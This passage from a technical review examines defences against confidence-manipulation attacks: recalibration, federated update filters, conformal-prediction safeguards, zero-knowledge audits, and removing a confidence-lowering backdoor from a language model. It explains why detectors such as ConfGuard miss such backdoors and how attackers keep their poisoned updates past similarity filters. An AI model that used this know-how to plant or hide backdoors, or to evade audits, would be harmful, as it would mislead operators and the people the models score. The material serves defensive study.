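An operator who suspects a model's confidence is wrong would probably try recalibration first, because it needs only some labelled cases and doesn't change the model. Lee and colleagues tested four recalibration methods on models that malicious participants had helped train at the wrong temperature.

### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression were mentioned earlier. The other two methods are Platt scaling and histogram binning. Platt scaling passes a raw score $z$ through the curve $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$ and fits the slope $a$ and offset $b$. Histogram binning sorts cases into bins by score, then replaces each score with the fraction of labelled cases in its bin that the model got right.

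Lee and colleagues gave each method 10, 50, 100, 250 or 500 labelled cases, then measured signed ECE. Temperature scaling worked best, though it did not restore normal calibration at every attack temperature. The other three methods improved little with more data and in several cases made the signed error larger. The paper plots these results but does not list the values.

Temperature scaling suits this attack because the attack itself changes the temperature. But a mixture of honest and malicious participants is harder to correct than a uniform change, because different probabilities need different temperatures. In the simplified calculation with 26% attackers and $\tau=3$, true probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 become about 0.855, 0.957 and 0.992. Repairing them exactly would take temperatures of about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6. A single temperature of 1.4 gives 0.78, 0.90 and 0.97, which removes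 most of the distortion.

The poor results of the other methods are surprising. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all make average confidence match accuracy on the data used to fit them, almost by construction. With 500 representative cases and a model that is 68% accurate, the standard error of measured accuracy is about two points, so signed ECE on new cases should be within a few points of zero. The methods may have failed because of how the researchers extended them to many labels. A common extension fits a separate map for each label and then rescales the results to add up to 1, which can undo the match. With ten labels and ten cases, each map would also have only about one positive example to learn from. The calibration data may also not have resembled the test data. This experiment therefore doesn't show that only temperature scaling can work.

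Recalibration does much less against an attack that changes the order of the scores, because most methods keep that order. Histogram binning is an exception, since it may give a low bin a high score. In the Mirage experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy in the targeted confidence bin exceeded confidence by 58 points, so histogram binning would raise the scores in that bin from about 19% to about 78%. On the Adult income data, the gap in the targeted bin was only 9 points, because many genuinely doubtful cases had similar scores. Binning would raise everyone in that bin from about 55% to about 64%, although the model's predictions are correct for about 76% of the targeted people. Binning cannot separate the targeted people from the doubtful cases, because it gives everyone in the bin the same score.

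### When the held-out labels are poisoned

Recalibrating on held-out labels from the same poisoned pool as the training data leaves the distortion in place or adds to it, because those labels already match the distorted scores.

An attacker could also leave the training data alone and poison only the held-out labels used to fit the temperature, which changes the model's confidence but not its predicted labels. Suppose a well-calibrated model with two labels gives 95% confidence to each of 500 held-out cases and is right about 475 of them. Flipping 100 labels at random lowers its apparent accuracy to about 77%. The best-fitting temperature is then about 2.4, which lowers every 95% score to 77%. Raising confidence takes fewer changes if the attacker knows the model's predictions. Relabelling the 25 errors to match those predictions raises apparent accuracy to 100%, so the best-fitting temperature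 shrinks towards zero and every score rises towards 100%.

A developer might notice that accuracy on the held-out data is 77% or 100% when other tests give 95%. The safest precaution is to get the calibration labels from a separate source and check them by hand, which is practical for a few hundred cases. This is harder in federated learning because representative data are scarce and, as Lee and colleagues point out, the calibration has to be repeated as the shared model changes.

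### Filtering the updates in federated learning

Instead of repairing the finished model, a server can try to keep malicious updates out of it. Lee and colleagues tested three rules for doing this:

- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on a small trusted dataset, and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, on the theory that one attacker may control several accounts.
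- MultiKrum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours and averages only those.

None of the defenses stopped the attack. With FoolsGold and MultiKrum, accuracy fell below about 50%, and the attackers' temperature still shifted signed ECE in the intended direction. FLTrust kept accuracy much higher and reduced the overconfidence caused by high temperatures, but the model remained strongly underconfident when the attackers trained at low temperatures.

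These rules screen for updates that point in the wrong direction. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, updates from participants who shifted their labels had a cosine similarity of 0.31 or less with an honest update, and updates with added noise had 0.04 or less. Updates from the temperature attack had a similarity of at least 0.90. The attackers keep it this high by adjusting their learning rate to compensate for the changed temperature. Without that adjustment, their updates drifted away from the honest direction as local training continued, especially at low temperatures.

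The set-up may also have made filtering unusually hard. In theory, MultiKrum tolerates only one attacker among five updates. If the defence test, like the main experiments, had 13 attackers among 50 participants, about 39% of the rounds would include two or more attackers, and about one round in ten would have an attacking majority. A rule that follows the majority would then sometimes have favoured the attackers' updates. Discarding one or two updates out of five also wastes much of the honest participants' work, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. Using 50 updates per round would test the filters more fairly.

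A server could check confidence directly by running each returned model on trusted data, which FLTrust already requires, and comparing the model's mean confidence with its accuracy. Lee and colleagues argue that calibration is a more sensitive signal than accuracy for auditing this attack, but they did not test a filter that uses it. Such a filter would need a wide tolerance, because honest participants with unusual data would also return models with unusual confidence.

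### Defences against poisoned images

Li and colleagues tested their attack on conformal prediction against three defences, using CIFAR-10 with 2% of the training data poisoned. MaxUp trains on several randomly altered copies of each image and minimises the worst loss among them. Adversarial Poisoning deliberately trains on poisoned data to make the model resistant. EPIC is the only one that removes data, using gradients to identify likely poisons during training.

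The table shows how much the targets' prediction sets shrink under four conformal scores. One of these, APS, scores a label by adding up the probabilities of all labels that the model ranks above it.

| Defence | Basic score | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 54% | 49% |
| MaxUp | 34% | 32% | 49% | 26% |
| Adversarial Poisoning | 39% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
| EPIC | 38% | 33% | 42% | 38% |

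Li and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective. But random noise alone may have shrunk the sets by almost a third, so the attack may account for almost none of the 34% reduction that remains under MaxUp with the basic score. The evidence is stronger for RAPS, where the remaining reduction is at least 41%. The standard errors under the defences range from 4 to 10 points, so the experiment is too imprecise to rank the three defences.

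### Removing a backdoor from a language model

Zeng and colleagues tried three defences against the backdoor that lowers a language model's confidence in multiple-choice answers. They tested the defences only on Mistral-7B and only against the text trigger, which had a 100% success rate before any defence.

The first defence tested was to fine-tune the model on 2,000 new questions without the trigger, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. The backdoored model already behaves correctly on ordinary questions, so training on more of them should do little to change how it responds to the trigger.

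ONION, the second defence, targets out-of-place words. It deletes words whose removal makes the text more predictable to a smaller language model, here QWen2-1.5B. This lowered the attack's success rate to 98%. ONION should work best against an inserted string, so it would probably do even worse against the syntactic trigger, which uses only ordinary wording.

The third defence, pruning, removes the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero, and it lowered the attack's success rate to 76.8%. If this figure comes from the entropy measure, on which random effects score about 50%, pruning went roughly halfway towards making the trigger harmless. The paper does not report the pruned model's accuracy, and removing a fifth of the parameters could worsen its answers to ordinary inputs. The success rate also does not measure the size of the shift in confidence, so a defence could have removed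 most of the shift and still appear to have failed.

### Detectors that look for high confidence

Some backdoor detectors look for excessive confidence. ConfGuard, from Wang and colleagues, monitors the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as a language model writes. It raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99.

ConfGuard works because ordinary backdoors make a model memorise a fixed text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer makes three passes through them, the attacker's text appears 3,000 times, while each clean example appears three times. The model learns to produce that text with consistently high confidence, whereas ordinary writing contains points where several continuations are plausible. Wang and colleagues report that ConfGuard detects nearly 100% of triggered outputs in most settings, with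 few false alarms and almost no delay.

ConfGuard cannot detect a backdoor that lowers confidence, because the backdoor flattens the probabilities instead of concentrating them, and the attacker has no fixed text for the model to memorise. ConfGuard also needs eleven confident tokens to raise an alarm, but an answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so it would miss even a trigger that raised confidence in such an answer.

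An earlier detector for image models relies on a similar assumption. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue that an effective backdoor normally needs high confidence on the poisoned training images. In one experiment, once the backdoor succeeded 85% of the time, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean ones. For each label, their detector learns a small patch that changes the model's predictions on the images it classifies most confidently, then applies the patch to those it classifies least confidently. If the high-confidence images contain a trigger, the patch tends to work by covering it, so the patch has little effect on images without the trigger. The detector uses this difference to identify the backdoor.

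An attack that lowers confidence would place the triggered images among the least confident rather than the most, and it has no target label. The detector would therefore compare the wrong groups, although nobody appears to have tested it against such an attack. Looking for unusually low confidence instead would produce many false alarms, since every model is unsure about some cases. A more specific test would delete or reword parts of an input and check whether confidence rises sharply while the answer stays the same.

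### An audit of a secret model

These defences assume that the person running them wants the model to be sound. In Mirage the owner is the attacker, so an outsider has to check the model, which the owner may refuse to reveal. Rabanser and colleagues designed the Confidential Guardian audit for this situation. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret information without revealing anything else about it.

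The audit runs as follows:

1. The owner commits to a model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the auditor cannot see the contents and the owner cannot change them later.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known labels.
3. The owner runs the committed model on every case and proves that each set of probabilities really came from it.
4. For each case, the proof takes the highest probability as the confidence and assigns the case to a confidence bin. It keeps three hidden totals for each bin, which are the number of cases, the sum of their confidences and the number of correct labels.
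5. The proof compares accuracy with mean confidence in every bin. The auditor learns only whether all the gaps are within a published tolerance $\alpha$.

The owner also has to prove that each score a customer receives came from the committed model. Otherwise a lender could pass the audit with one model and score customers with another, or invent low scores.

The table shows how long the audit takes per case for each of the five models on which Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage. A full audit takes that time multiplied by the number of cases in the reference set. The times come from a laptop that simulated both parties, and those for the two image models are estimates.

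| Model | Reference cases | Time per case | Full audit | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 420 | 0.033 seconds | 14 seconds | 0.37 |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 seconds | 63 minutes | 0.11 |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 seconds | 2 hours | 0.09 |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 seconds | 18 days | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | under 333 seconds | under 39 days | 0.58 |

For a lender with a small tabular model, the audit is quick enough to repeat, and proving each applicant's score takes less than a second. Auditing a UTKFace model would require the two parties to exchange about 6 terabytes of data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using a smaller reference set. A smaller set saves time but makes distorted confidence in a small group harder to detect. For example, an audit with a random sample of 500 CIFAR-100 images would take under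 two days, but the sample would contain only about five images of willow trees.

### Setting the tolerance and choosing the cases

Checking every bin is stricter than checking ECE. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic tolerance for ECE. The attacked Credit and Adult models have ECEs of 0.029 and 0.023, so an auditor who allowed 0.03 would pass both, even though the gaps in their targeted bins, 0.11 and 0.09, are well above 0.03.

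Honest models would also fail the same per-bin tolerance of 0.03. ECE is a weighted average of the gaps in the bins, so at least one bin must have a gap at least as large as the ECE. The honest CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models have ECEs of about 0.066 and 0.067, and the honest model for the synthetic points has 0.033, so all three would fail. If an auditor allowed 0.10 to avoid this, the targeted bin of the attacked Adult model would pass. The tolerance therefore has to depend on the task, but the auditor has no honest version of the owner's model from which to set it.

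Chance also makes measured accuracy unreliable in small bins. In a bin of 50 cases where the true accuracy is 55%, the measured accuracy will be off by seven percentage points or more about a third of the time. An auditor needs either many cases in each bin or a tolerance that widens when a bin has few.

The audit fails if the reference set leaves out the people the owner targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference set, the attack became steadily harder to detect. When they had removed all of them, the only remaining sign was slight underconfidence outside the targeted region, which would not be reliable evidence.

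An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group can do better by collecting a reference set from that group alone, so that genuinely doubtful cases from other groups no longer dilute the gap. On Adult, the gap would grow from 9 points to about 21, the difference between 76% accuracy and the 55% target. But the auditor needs some idea of whom the owner has targeted, and the group might be as narrowly defined as the one in the Credit experiment. A backdoor is even harder to audit, because a reference set without the trigger cannot reveal it.

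Reference data that the owner has never seen give the strongest test, but they can be expensive to collect. The protocol can instead use the owner's own data and keep them secret, but the auditor then has to trust the owner to choose representative cases. A dishonest lender could leave out the group it had targeted.

### Innocent causes of miscalibration

Rabanser and colleagues assume that the owner calibrated the model before the audit. They say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation and does not prove manipulation. Perfect calibration is uncommon in practice, particularly for rare classes and in regions with little data.

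Ordinary training can harm a language model's calibration more than some attacks do. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the pretrained model's ECE on a set of multiple-choice questions as about 0.007, which is well calibrated. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, the ECE was about 0.074. That rise is several times larger than the one Mirage caused on Credit or Adult. In 2026, Biéchy and colleagues still found the problem in reasoning models, and Khan and Misri found it in Laya, which was overconfident by 6.6 points even with clean labels.

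Overconfidence across all inputs is common and is weak evidence of poisoning. A model that is 94% accurate on one narrow group of inputs but only 60% confident about them is more suspicious, because a group that is hard to classify would normally have low accuracy too. Rabanser and colleagues found that Mirage left a visible outlier at the targeted confidence level in a plot of accuracy against confidence. However, careless labelling of one group's training examples could leave a similar outlier.

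In principle, an owner could offer partial assurance with a zero-knowledge proof that the model came from a declared training procedure. Rabanser and colleagues consider current methods for this infeasible except for simple models. Such a proof also would not verify the quality of the data, so an owner who used soft labels to make the model falsely uncertain could truthfully prove that ordinary training had produced it.

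### Limiting what each poison can do

Another approach is to build the system so that a few poisoned examples cannot affect its output, whatever they contain. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* applies this approach to conformal prediction. A prediction set is coverage reliable if the attacker cannot remove any label from it, and size reliable if the attacker cannot add one. These properties apply to individual prediction sets, whereas the usual conformal guarantee concerns average coverage. They are defined relative to the set that clean data would have produced, so a reliable set can still omit the true label.

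To protect the calibration data, the method divides them into $k$ separate parts and computes a prediction set from each. A label enters the final set only if it appears in more than $h$ of the $k$ sets. The method chooses $h$ so that average coverage on clean data stays at the desired level. Each poisoned example lies in only one part, so $r$ poisons can change at most $r$ of the sets. Let $m_{\text{in}}$ be the smallest number of sets that support any label in the final set, and $m_{\text{out}}$ the largest number that support any label outside it. The theorem states that the final set is

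$$\text{coverage reliable if } m_{\text{in}}-r>h,\qquad\text{size reliable if } m_{\text{out}}+r\le h,$$

provided that every part is large enough for the attacker to be unable to empty it by deleting examples.

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, $k$ was 22 and the desired coverage was 90%. The formula for $h$ then gives 17, so a label needs support from at least 18 of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all 22 survives four poisons, because $22-4=18$, but not five. A label that appears in none stays out even after 17 poisons. This is why the method protects better against added labels than against removed ones. With 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable against four poisons, and more than 87% were size reliable against 15. The first figure includes empty sets, which are trivially coverage reliable because they have no labels to remove. At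 least 6% of the sets were empty, since the sets contained 0.94 labels on average.

This protection barely enlarges the prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, sets averaged fewer than four labels with up to 26 parts. At 90% coverage, each part needs at least nine calibration examples, plus one for every poison it must withstand.

### Protecting the training data costs more

The method splits the training data into parts and trains a separate classifier on each. It assigns each image to a part by a fixed calculation on the image, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding an example does not change where the others go. The classifiers vote, and a label's conformal score depends on its share of the votes. The prediction set includes every label whose score reaches a threshold $t$.

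Each inserted, deleted or relabelled example can change one classifier and therefore one vote on each image. But poisoned classifiers also score the calibration data, so the attacker can move the threshold too. The method computes the lowest score $s_{\min}(x,y)$ that $r$ poisons could give each label in the set, and the highest threshold $t_{\max}$ that they could produce. The set for input $x$ is coverage reliable if

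$$s_{\min}(x,y)\ge t_{\max}\quad\text{for every label } y \text{ in the set}.$$

As a rough example, suppose there are 100 classifiers and a label needs about 30 votes to enter the set. Four poisons could reduce a label's votes from 40 to 36 and raise the requirement to about 34, so the label would stay in the set. A label with 35 votes could drop to 31, below that requirement. A label therefore needs a margin of about $2r$ votes to be protected against $r$ poisons.

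With 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and four poisoned examples, just over 34% of the prediction sets were still provably coverage reliable. The sets averaged 3.18 labels out of ten, more than three times as many as with one classifier trained on all the data, mainly because each of the 100 classifiers is trained on only about 500 of the 50,000 images and is therefore less accurate. When the attacker could poison three training examples and three calibration examples, just over 31% of the sets were coverage reliable, and the sets averaged 3.41 labels.

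These guarantees cover far fewer poisons than the published attacks use. Li and colleagues poisoned 900 to 1,000 images in their main test, and their smallest attack used over 200. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a guarantee against four insertions or deletions covers only two altered images. Dividing the data more finely would extend the guarantee to more poisons but weaken each classifier further. The method might resist larger attacks in practice, since the theorem assumes the worst possible poisons, but the paper reports no trials against an actual attack.

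Unlike detectors, the guarantee holds for any input, including one that contains a trigger, as long as the number of poisoned examples stays within the budget. It does not help when the attacker runs the training, because the attacker could skip the partitioning.

### Certified thresholds for poisoned calibration data

An operator worried only about the calibration data can keep one model and adjust the conformal threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker has changed at most $k$ calibration examples to lower coverage. The attacker can give difficult calibration cases labels to which the model assigns high probability, which lowers the threshold $\hat q$ and makes the prediction sets too small.

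The defence considers every clean dataset the attacker could have started from, finds the largest $\hat q$ that any of them would give, and uses it as the threshold. Because the true clean dataset is among them, average coverage stays at or above the desired level. A standard optimisation program finds the threshold in a few minutes.

The table shows the results for changed labels on CIFAR-10, with a desired coverage of 90%.

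| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, certified threshold | Mean set size on clean data, certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Changing one label lowered coverage by 2.5 points. With the stated calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples, the drop should be at most about one point, because changing one label can move the threshold past only one score. The label experiment may have used fewer examples. A single label would matter much less in a larger calibration set.

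Zargarbashi and colleagues also considered an attacker who slightly changes the calibration images but not their labels. If the attacker could change only three images, certified sets averaged about 1.8 labels. If the attacker could change all of them, the average was 3.2 labels for very small changes and 7.3 for changes about twice as large. A set of seven labels out of ten excludes only three, so the guarantee is useful only when the operator can trust most of the calibration data or rule out all but tiny changes.

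A certified threshold prevents coverage from falling too low, but it does not protect against an attacker who wants the sets to be too large. The attacker can raise $\hat q$ by giving easy calibration cases labels to which the model assigns low probability, and the defence then raises it further. In a hospital where clinicians review every referral with more than one label, the certified threshold would add still more reviews to those caused by the attack. The majority vote over separate calibration parts limits this attack too, because it also bounds how many labels the attacker can add to the sets.
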